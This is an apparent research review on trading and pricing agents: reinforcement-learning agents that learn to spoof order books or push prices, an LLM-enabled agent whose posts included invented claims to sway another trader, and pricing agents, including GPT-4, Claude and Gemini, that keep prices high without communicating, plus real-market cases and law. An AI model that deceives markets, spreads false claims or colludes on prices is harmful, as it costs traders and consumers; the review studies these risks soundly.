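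In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) study spoofing on cryptocurrency exchanges. They train a network to predict price movements from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price, both of which Byrd's detector did not use. A detector that estimates an order's effect on the price may be harder to fool by rearranging the sequence of orders. But large honest orders also move prices, so the detector would still need a way to tell them from spoofs.

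The deceived traders in Byrd's market were also programs. They followed a fixed rule and never learned that large bids kept disappearing, as a firm losing money every day presumably would. Still, programs are realistic victims. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading firms named volume imbalance as one of the main inputs to their algorithms. Misleading such a program can cost its owners money even if nobody at the firm forms a false belief. *The Agentic Regulator* concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often", but the experiments it cites used simulated markets, some of which researchers set up specifically to study spoofing.

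### How much of the strategy did the designers supply?

An agent that picks "spoof" from a list of actions has discovered much less than one that assembles a spoof from ordinary trades. The agent in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) had such a list, with honest and manipulative versions of buying and selling. It moved around a small grid whose squares represented levels of investment growth, with a blocked square for a lack of willing trading partners. By assumption, manipulation could move this obstacle out of the way.

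From one square, the agent could reach its goal in two steps by manipulating or four by trading honestly. Manipulation was among the best choices in most squares when both kinds of action cost the same. It stopped being worthwhile once Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised its cost from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine. When they made manipulation less reliable instead, it remained a best choice in some squares even if it worked only 10% of the time. These results show when spoofing is worthwhile under the chosen assumptions, but they are not evidence that an agent would invent it.

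Byrd's agent had to combine ordinary actions to spoof, which is stronger evidence. But the agent had a small space to search, because seven yes-or-no features allow at most 128 situations. Byrd had also already checked that a spoofing strategy could work with the available features and actions.

Cartea and colleagues asked a more general question, namely when spoofing is the best policy for any algorithm that learns to trade well. They modeled a market maker whose reward at each step is

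change in wealth − α × (number of shares held)²

The second term penalizes the risk of holding or owing shares. With a lower α, the market maker tolerates more of that risk. The market maker can place small or large limit orders, trade immediately, or do nothing. If it owns a share and wants to sell, it can place a large bid now, which makes the book buy-heavy, and then offer its share at the next step, when a buyer is more likely to appear.

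Using the Nasdaq data, they found that the best policy included spoofing at some values of α for all six stocks they tested. A market maker that tolerated more risk spoofed more, because it was more willing to risk someone accepting the fake bid. A large enough α ruled out spoofing, so a developer's ordinary choice of risk tolerance could determine whether an agent learns to spoof.

The model makes spoofing easier in some respects. A large order always disappears before the next step, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn to cancel it. Other traders can accept only one share of it, which limits the spoofer's risk. In the basic version, a large order also always shifts the balance of the order book. When Cartea and colleagues relaxed this assumption, their conditions still held for most of the stocks if the order worked between 50% and 80% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it had to work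 at least 80% of the time, and up to 96% at some trading speeds.

In another simulation, two market makers both used learning algorithms. Under some starting conditions, they took advantage of each other's fake orders, which led to more spoofing than with one alone. The algorithms did this without communicating, much like the pricing agents that learn to keep prices high without an agreement.

### Moving the price with real trades

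An agent can also manipulate a price without placing any fake orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent that had to begin and end each session with no shares. The simulated price had no tendency to rise or fall by itself, so the agent could expect to profit only by moving it.

In this market, buying raises the price and selling lowers it. The lasting change in price is proportional to the size of the trade raised to the power 0.1, so a purchase one tenth as large moves the price 79% as much. Each trade also has an extra cost proportional to the square of its size, and the smaller purchase incurs only 1% of that cost. A trader can therefore push the price up cheaply with many small purchases and then sell everything at the higher price.

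The agent was given none of these rules, only the time, its holdings and the current price. Yet after 500 practice sessions, it bought steadily for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one. Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 new sessions at each of three levels of volatility, meaning the size of the price's random movements. It made a statistically significant profit at the low and intermediate levels but not at the high one.

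The high level was the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on the daily movements of Microsoft's shares. The intermediate level was less than a fifth as large. At the high level, even a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market made no significant profit in the test. The experiment shows that an agent can find this kind of manipulation in a quiet market, but gives little reason to expect the manipulation to work in a typical large stock.

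The training reward also makes the result harder to interpret. It counted the price of shares the agent bought as a gain, although buying them costs money, and Tsaknaki and colleagues note that this pushed the agent towards buying. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. In both cases the agent had to end with zero shares, so this rule and the reward formula may explain part of what looks like a discovered strategy.

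This simulation has no other traders, only a formula for how the price responds. In a real market, the price responds because people and programs trade on what they see, so a similar agent would exploit their reactions, again without a model of those traders.

### An agent that controls social media posts

Byrd later gave a trading agent a more direct way to influence others. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), the agent chose two numbers at each step. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set how positive or negative its social media post about the stock would be. The language model Llama 3.2 wrote the post. Another trading program read a sample of recent posts, estimated their sentiment, and bought or sold accordingly.

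The agent's reward depended only on the value of its own holdings, and it had no information about what the second number did. In a market that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund, its average daily profit was $533 without the posts and $803 with them. Some posts contained invented facts. One falsely claimed that 10,000 shares had just been sold, and accused other traders of manipulating the price.

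Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other program, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Results varied so much between trials that a difference of $270 could easily be due to chance, and Byrd reports no test of significance. The program that read the posts lost only about $2.50 more per day, so its losses can't account for the extra profit. The agent might instead have gained from how the other program's trades moved the price, but Byrd doesn't separate these effects. Byrd also evaluated the posts only on the trading periods that the agent had trained on.

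Even so, the design shows how easily a company could create this incentive. Once a developer connects a profit-seeking agent to a writing tool, training can adjust the mood of the agent's posts along with its other actions.

### Laws that depend on intent

American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" in futures and other derivatives markets. The spoofing clause mentions only intent, while a neighboring clause on trading at the close of the market covers both intentional and reckless conduct, as the text in *Deterring Disruption in the Derivatives Markets* shows.

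In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban, explained how it interprets this clause. Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* (2015) summarizes the main points. A single instance can violate the ban, and an order can be a spoof even if another trader accepts part of it, but reckless or negligent trading is not spoofing. Byrd suggests that an agent's accidental spoofing may therefore not violate the ban.

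With ordinary software, prosecutors can look for intent in the instructions. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the ban on spoofing. The programmer who built his trading software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. A firm that trains an agent to maximize profit doesn't have to ask for decoys, and its engineers may not know what the agent has learned. A claim of ignorance would be harder to believe if the engineers had watched the agent cancel almost every large order for months and left it running.

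Other laws narrow the gap that the spoofing ban leaves in American law. Another CFTC rule prohibits intentional or reckless manipulative schemes, so it might cover a firm that ignored clear warnings. For shares, Cartea and colleagues point to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which also prohibits manipulation. They say that court decisions under it roughly succeed in making spoofing illegal but are unclear.

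A test based on the intent to cancel also misses some manipulation that is clearly deliberate. In Cartea and colleagues' model, the market maker sometimes does better if another trader accepts its large bid, because the market maker can then quickly resell in the buy-heavy book that the bid created. A human who used this strategy would want the bid to be accepted. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained made only real trades, so it had no orders to cancel.

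The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends more on effects. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and Britain kept the same basic rule after leaving the EU. Regulators can apply this rule to a learned strategy without proving that anyone planned it, although criminal cases generally require more. They must still decide which signals are misleading, because a large order placed in good faith can also move the price and then be withdrawn when circumstances change.

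EU rules also require firms to test their trading algorithms to make sure the algorithms don't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. This duty applies before an agent has harmed anyone. Byrd similarly proposes that regulators recommend or require several detectors of unwanted behavior to guide agents during training. Firms would need to keep other detectors for the final test, because an agent can learn to pass the detectors it was trained with while still misleading other traders.

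## Pricing agents in simulation: high prices without agreement

Unlike a spoofing agent, which profits from false beliefs about supply or demand, a pricing agent can make buyers worse off without misleading anyone, because it only posts a price that everyone can see. In simulated markets, pairs of pricing agents have repeatedly settled on prices well above the competitive level, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

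This is *tacit collusion* in the broad sense of keeping prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication. Many economists reserve "collusion" for sellers who keep prices up by punishing anyone who undercuts them. A cleverer rival could profit by undercutting agents that don't punish it, but would gain nothing by undercutting agents that do. Researchers broadly agree that the simulated prices are high but disagree about whether punishment supports them.

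### Two sellers and a demand formula

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the market that most later studies use. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period they set their prices at the same time, and a formula gives the share of buyers who choose firm 1:

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

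The 1 at the end represents people who buy from neither firm. A firm's profit is its share multiplied by its price minus 1.

| Price charged by both firms | Each firm's share | People who buy nothing | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47% | 6% | 0.223 |
| 1.775 (typical learned price) | 42% | 17% | 0.322 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36% | 27% | 0.337 |

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the monopoly price maximizes the two firms' combined profit. Researchers score results on a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is the monopoly outcome, but some apply it to prices (the *price index*) and others to profits (the *profit index*). The learned price of 1.775 scores 0.67 on the price index and 0.86 on the profit index, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price. The two indices therefore can't be compared directly.

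At a price of 1.775, each firm has a reason to undercut. If one cuts its price to 1.60 and the other doesn't react, the first firm's profit rises from 0.322 to about 0.353 and the other's falls to 0.227.

The simulations represent buyers only through this formula, so buyers don't wait for a sale, look for a third shop or stop trusting a seller who keeps changing prices. The simulations show how sellers learn to respond to each other, and any harm to buyers has to be calculated from the formula.

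### Q-learning step by step

Each firm's agent uses *Q-learning*, with a table of ratings much like the one in Byrd's spoofing experiment. The agent can choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 ratings. In each period, the agent looks up the row for the previous period's prices and chooses from it, usually taking the highest-rated price and sometimes a random one. It then adjusts the rating of the price it charged:

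new rating = 0.85 × old rating + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best rating in the next state)

Suppose the old rating is 6.00, the profit is 0.322 and the best rating in the next state is 6.20. The new rating is 5.10 + 0.15 × 6.212, or 6.03. For comparison, earning 0.322 in every period forever is worth 0.322/0.05 = 6.44 at this discount rate.

Random choices become rarer over time. At the settings Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, an agent picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends once the preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which typically takes between 400,000 and several million periods.

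Nothing in the table represents what anyone wants, believes or intends. The rival appears only as a number that helps select a row, and buyers affect the ratings only through profit. Yet across 1,000 runs the agents reached an average profit index of 0.85. When Calvano and colleagues cut the weight on future profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Agents with no memory of the last prices also priced close to the competitive level. The team concluded that the high prices depended on what each agent had learned about the consequences of a price cut.

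### The forced price cut

To measure those consequences, the researchers took pairs of agents that had finished training and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, choosing the cut with the largest immediate gain. Both agents then followed their tables again. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and over the next five to seven periods both prices usually climbed back to where they had started. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that had been forced to cut its price earned less overall than if it had left its price alone.

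Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They also noted that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. They argued that this would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point, but that a punishment might well go further than the cut that provoked it.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs of agents in the same market and switched learning off before testing them. The study reproduced the original result. The average price index was 0.67. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 pairs, and both prices recovered in 1,006. The forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs, with an average gain of 0.035 at first and an average loss of 0.208 afterwards.

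They then forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction to price rises. This reaction makes little sense as a deterrent to undercutting, because the agent that raised its price had just given its rival extra customers. An agent could in theory punish any departure from the usual prices, so this test isn't decisive alone. But it weakens the argument from small cuts, since prices fell below their starting point with no undercutting to punish.

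The recovery also reveals little about the agents' strategies and isn't evidence of a threat. Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two, and because there are only 225 possible combinations, the sequence must eventually repeat. In each of 914 pairs of agents, every starting combination led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so those pairs will recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their runs, but took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Trained pairs did so 99% of the time and almost three times as fast, so training clearly had some effect.

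Next, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each agent with one from another training run, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The index was no higher, at 0.138, when the agents' original pairs had settled on the same price. This counts against the explanation that the agents had real punishment strategies but clashed because they had settled on different prices.

The agents did badly even with an opponent scripted to cooperate. It started with high prices and would switch to the competitive price forever if anyone undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the trained agents had undercut it.

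The strongest evidence against the punishment theory comes from price cuts that nobody had tested. Instead of cutting its price once and then returning to its old habits, a seller can follow any sequence of prices that exploits how its rival reacts. By the audit's calculation, the best such sequence against each rival's fixed table would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one agent could gain.

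This differs greatly from the original report that neither agent could do better in about half of the runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 check covered only one-step changes, while theirs covered whole plans. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. When they trained five pairs of agents with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

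The high prices are a robust result in this market. The agents' tables deter a seller from cutting its price for one period and then returning to its old table, but they don't deter a seller that can work out how its rival will react. Prices stay high because neither agent ever tries the more profitable plans.

### Why do the prices stay high?

One explanation is that the agents explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the high prices to correlated errors. Agents that learn side by side tend to charge high or low prices at the same time, so each compares its profit when both prices are high with its profit when both are low, and rarely observes what it would earn as the only cheap seller. Calvano and colleagues hold that the agents have learned a genuine strategy of reward and punishment.

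These explanations suggest different results when researchers change the market, although their proponents might qualify the predictions.

| Explanation | More firms | Richer algorithms | New partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration | Unclear, since each agent has more to learn | Lower prices, if the algorithm can estimate what untried prices would earn | Fairly high prices, since each agent still overrates them |
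| Correlated errors | Lower prices, since more agents' errors must line up | Lower prices, if estimates no longer depend on what the agents happened to do together | Prices near the competitive level until the new partners have learned together |
| Genuine strategy | Lower prices, since undercutting pays more | High prices, reached faster and more reliably | High prices, at least among agents used to the same price |

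Adding firms lowers the profit index, from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, which is consistent with all three explanations. But when Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more time to explore, the index rose to about 0.75. It should have fallen if the agents simply needed more practice. The likely reason is that an agent makes most of its random choices while its rivals are also choosing at random, so it doesn't learn from them what it would earn by undercutting a rival whose behavior has settled.

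The evidence from richer algorithms is mixed. When Asker and colleagues had short-sighted agents calculate, after each period, what every other price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues responded in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore, and that agents exploring at random do learn genuine collusion.

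Correlated errors best explain the results with new partners, which are hard to reconcile with a punishment strategy that each agent keeps when its partner changes. But high prices can return if the newly matched agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their agents with learning switched on, the profit index dropped to about 0.20 and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

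Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether firms would choose such agents. In their simulations, each firm picks a type of trained agent and a rule for how quickly it adapts to its opponent. When the firms had equal costs, some combinations kept prices high and gave neither firm a reason to switch. When costs were unequal, high prices became much rarer. By contrast, the profit index in the 2020 study stayed above 0.7 even when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, but both firms in that study had to use the same algorithm with the same settings. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats between the trained agents, so they too found high prices without deterrence.

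### Faster learners

One reason to doubt that Q-learning matters outside a laboratory is that it learns slowly, and a million hourly price changes would take more than a century. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) therefore tested *soft actor-critic*, a deep-learning method in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price is and another chooses the price. A neural network needs less experience than a Q-learning table because what it learns about a price of 1.70 also changes its estimates for similar prices such as 1.74, which the table treats as unrelated.

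These agents took about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly price changes. Their profit index averaged only about 0.3, ranging from 0.1 to 0.6 across runs, and was about 0.25 with three firms. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In the others it usually gained no more than a few hundredths of a percent, so the agents had little reason to undercut each other even where it went unpunished.

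Frick also mentions a different deep-learning method that reached a profit index above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. A rival could easily have exploited this, but the other agent had learned to do the same. So a more complex algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a more complex strategy, and the fastest route to high prices involved no punishment. Frick didn't pair the agents with ones they hadn't trained with or calculate the best strategy against them, so it isn't known whether the 36% would pass the audit's harder tests.

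### Bidding in an electricity market

In many electricity markets, power stations bid the prices at which they are willing to generate, and the grid operator buys the cheapest combination that the transmission lines can carry. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators that learned to bid in 18 versions of this market, each for 100,000 rounds. They saw prices across the network but not each other's bids.

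High prices are especially hard to interpret here. When a line is full, cheap power can't get through, and a generator on the far side can charge more without anyone's cooperation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore selected three of the most suspicious versions and put each through three tests:

- They forced one generator to bid for the largest immediate profit, and checked whether the others lowered their bids and later raised them again.
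- They retrained the agents with very little memory or concern for the future, and checked whether this reaction disappeared.
- They let the generators take turns choosing their best immediate reply, and checked whether an early gain turned into lower profits.

Two low-demand versions passed all three tests. The third, with higher demand, failed them all even though its prices were well above the competitive level. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute this result to the limits of the network. Even in the two versions that passed, bids stayed high after the agents lost their memory, so the network must be partly responsible for those prices too.

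The evidence for collusion in the other two is suggestive at most. The first test resembles the forced price cut, and there was no forced price rise to compare it with. The second test can't show whether the agents' earlier reactions were punishments, because an agent with almost no memory can't react to any disturbance. During training, the networks that evaluated the agents' bids could also use information about the whole market, which real competitors wouldn't give each other.

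### Language models as sellers

A firm can use a language model to set prices without first giving it any practice at pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the 2020 market for 300 periods. Each copy was told to maximize long-run profit and was given its cost, recent prices, and its own sales and profits. It also wrote short plans and notes for itself to use in the next period. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or price wars, and the agents couldn't send each other messages, unlike the shop-running models that talked their rivals into price floors.

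Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each, and prices ended up above the competitive level under both. One set repeated that the agent should avoid actions that reduce profit. The other included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more, which gave GPT-4 no information it lacked. The first set led to clearly higher prices than the second and to profits close to the monopoly level. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without any thought of collusion. Fish and colleagues report that the main findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

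Because the agents wrote down their plans, Fish and colleagues could test whether what they wrote affected their prices. They returned to an early period of a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its notes and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Inserting a sentence about undercutting instead lowered the price by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't fully explain the changes.

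The evidence for retaliation is weaker. Under the instructions that produced higher prices, a price cut of 0.10 by one agent was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period. Fish and colleagues call this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, but such a small response would hardly deter an agent from undercutting its rival. The direction of the response does fit, since on average these agents follow a rival's price both up and down, whereas the Q-learners responded to a price rise with a cut.

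### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well use different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two far-sighted language-model agents took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting high prices. When one of them faced a Q-learner instead, it tried to establish a cooperative price, but the Q-learner didn't respond and lasting collusion never developed. The Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, so it was also facing an opponent it hadn't trained with.

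In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set as low as possible. In these markets, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over 20 runs of each market.

| Sellers | Price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
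| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers did not compete, and their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, which hurt both sides. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet they described the situation as stable cooperation.

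Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Markets with several models had an average profit index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The striking results for particular mixtures are also uncertain, because none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

Lee's data give little support to the idea that fear of retaliation keeps prices up. After the first 30 periods, Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 18% of the time, and Gemini 22%. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its plans and notes, compared with 4% for Claude, yet DeepSeek's markets were much more competitive.

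Gemini did the most to create the high prices, opening and settling higher than any other model. But in mixed markets, DeepSeek and Claude earned more than Gemini by charging a few cents less.

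## Pricing algorithms in fuel, online retail and rental markets

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret than evidence from simulations, because companies rarely reveal which software sets their prices or how it works. At German petrol stations, profit margins appear to have risen where all local competitors adopted pricing software. Some online sellers have raised prices with rules far simpler than Q-learning. In the best-known legal case, over American rents, landlords gave private data to a single software company, so they did not need to learn about each other from public prices.

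### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute, and drivers can see the prices on websites and apps. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017. Nobody had a list of the stations that bought it, so the team inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices.

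In a January 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues inferred which fuel stations had adopted pricing algorithms from three measures: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time a station took to respond to a rival. They used a statistical test to find the week in which each measure changed most sharply, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed within four weeks of each other. This rule identified 3,323 adopters among about 16,000 stations, and more than half of the adopters changed in the spring or summer of 2017.

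Adopters faced more competition than other stations even before 2017, so a simple comparison could mislead. The team therefore estimated the effect using only the part of a station's adoption predicted by how many of its brand's other stations had adopted. They used this measure because a brand's head office can subsidize software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. But the estimate would be wrong if the same brands also changed their pricing in other ways at about the same time.

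| Who adopted the software | Change in average margin, in cents per litre |
|---|---|
| A station with no competitor in its postal code | +0.3 (not significant) |
| A station with competitors in its postal code | +0.9 |
| One of two stations in a postal code | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Both stations in a postal code | +3.2 |

The last figure is a 38% increase in the margin. Prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 5.5 cents, partly because both stations adopted pricing algorithms in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

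Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, and it had no effect when only one of two rivals adopted it. Both findings suggest that the software changed how stations competed, rather than simply predicting demand better. When both rivals have the software, each has little reason to cut its price because the other can match the cut within minutes. A station that is the only one with the software can still gain by undercutting its slower neighbor.

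The stations' behavior fits this explanation. After both had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more undercut the other on about 10% of days; afterward, it almost never did. The first result is partly due to the method, which used faster responses to identify adopters, but that doesn't explain why stations responded faster only to price cuts.

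Margins rose slowly after both stations adopted, with an estimated increase of 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six, and 3.9 cents after a year. Only the last estimate was statistically significant at the usual level. Assad and colleagues think the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. We would also expect the delay if managers took a year to trust the software, or if vendors kept adjusting it.

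*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes a later version of the study, which both of them worked on. That version used four signs of adoption, including how stations responded to oil prices and the weather, to classify about 20% of stations as adopters. In markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, margins rose by almost 40%. Its similarity to the earlier result makes this finding more credible, but neither version shows what any station bought or whether neighboring stations bought from the same vendor.

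The software may not have learned by trial and error. The vendor a2i's published description is of a neural network that predicts outcomes from past data, and it doesn't mention experiments with prices. A trade magazine reported that German stations could buy a2i's product, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

### Fast and slow sellers online

Prices can also rise when only one seller has better software. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two changed prices within the hour, one daily, and two weekly, early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

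In the two-seller market from the simulations, a difference in pricing speed can raise both prices. When the firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1.473 and earns 0.223. If firm 1 can change its price only once a week and firm 2 immediately responds with its most profitable price, firm 1 knows that a low price would bring a quick cut from firm 2. Firm 1 therefore does best to charge about 1.64, and firm 2 responds with about 1.55. Firm 1 then earns 0.237 and firm 2 earns 0.295. Both prices rise without an agreement or a threat of punishment, and the faster firm charges less, as it did among the real retailers.

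Using a model fitted to the market, Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices at the five retailers by 5%. They needed a model because nobody could observe the same retailers without their software. Customers' loyalty to particular shops could also explain some of the price gap.

Pricing software seems to have lowered prices on Amazon at first. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that sellers who began using such tools cut their prices by 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Many of these tools simply undercut the cheapest rival. Software companies then added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage rivals to follow. A seller might set the program to undercut by one cent until the price reaches $20, then go back to $30.

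In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. If both effects applied to the same product, they would roughly cancel out, since a $100 price would fall to about $90 and then return to about $101. Resetting was still fairly rare in the data, but Musolff's model suggests that it could spread and push average prices up to the monopoly level.

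Pricing software may lower prices when it also sets advertising bids. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulates sellers that use such software. When buyers find it hard to compare products, the algorithms can learn to keep advertising bids low, which reduces sellers' costs and can bring prices below the competitive level. Data from Amazon are consistent with this result but are not direct evidence of the mechanism.

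### RealPage and private rental data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large landlords. In a case filed in August 2024, the U.S. Justice Department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information and that its software used this to set rents. The department's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* adds that the software limited rent cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information.

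Two petrol stations with separate pricing programs can learn about each other only from posted prices and their own sales. RealPage allegedly gave competing landlords a shared source of pricing advice, based on figures that competitors normally keep secret, such as occupancy and the rents tenants actually paid. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. Under such an arrangement, no program has to learn on its own that high prices can be sustained.

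Some of RealPage's software learned from data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describes trained models that predict whether someone will apply for a flat and whether a tenant will renew a lease. These are direct models of human behavior, but predicting a renewal is different from learning to collude through trial and error.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, and a July 2026 filing by the U.S. Department of Justice refers to it as a final judgment. The terms filed with the court include these requirements:

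- RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, with narrow exceptions.
- It may train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Its models may not identify geographic effects more local than a state.
- Any built-in limit on daily changes must restrict increases and decreases equally.
- It must accept a monitor appointed by the court.

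RealPage's settlement with the US Justice Department lasts seven years, or four if the department decides that it no longer needs to supervise the company, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and the settlement does not determine whether its earlier software broke the law. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* called it a green light for algorithmic price-fixing. The terms block the alleged sharing of private data, but RealPage may still use public information such as advertised rents. Landlords' programs could therefore still respond to each other's listed prices, much as petrol stations do.

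Several states are pursuing their own claims. In June 2026 the California Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the landlord LivCor and said the case against RealPage and three other property companies was continuing.

### Which systems learned?

In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) counted 185 pricing tools that 130 companies offer to online sellers. The tools range from fixed rules costing a few dozen euros a month to products that vendors say can learn and run price experiments. Calzolari and Hanspach relied on vendors' descriptions and could not inspect the software.

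| Market | How the software works | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol | Unknown, though vendors advertise AI | The delay before margins rose is suggestive |
| Allergy medicines online | Automatic responses to rivals' prices | The behavior fits fixed rules |
| Amazon resellers | Rules for undercutting and resetting | None needed for the price rises |
| American rents | Trained predictions of tenants' behavior | Yes, but the case concerns shared data |

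None of these is a confirmed case of separate learning systems discovering how to keep prices high. The German stations are the best candidate.

### Laws that require an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Two gas station owners who watch each other's posted prices and separately decide to keep their own high don't break it. Pricing algorithms that learn independently do much the same thing, so Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that decides on its own to adopt pricing software would not violate competition law in most countries.

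Courts have good reason to look for an agreement, because high prices can have innocent causes and nobody can read the pricing rule in a manager's head. Some economists argue that algorithms remove the second problem, since authorities could examine the code and ban rules that support collusion. This would work well for a rule such as "match every cut within five minutes". Authorities can't read a neural network's pricing rule from its code in this way, so they would have to test how the network behaves.

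The law is easier to apply when people make an agreement and use software to carry it out. Calzolari and Hanspach cite American and British cases against online sellers who used repricing software to fix prices. In the European Union's *Eturas* case, travel agents received a message through a booking system that it was capping discounts at 3%. The EU's top court ruled in 2016 that agents who knew about the message and did nothing to distance themselves from it could be liable.

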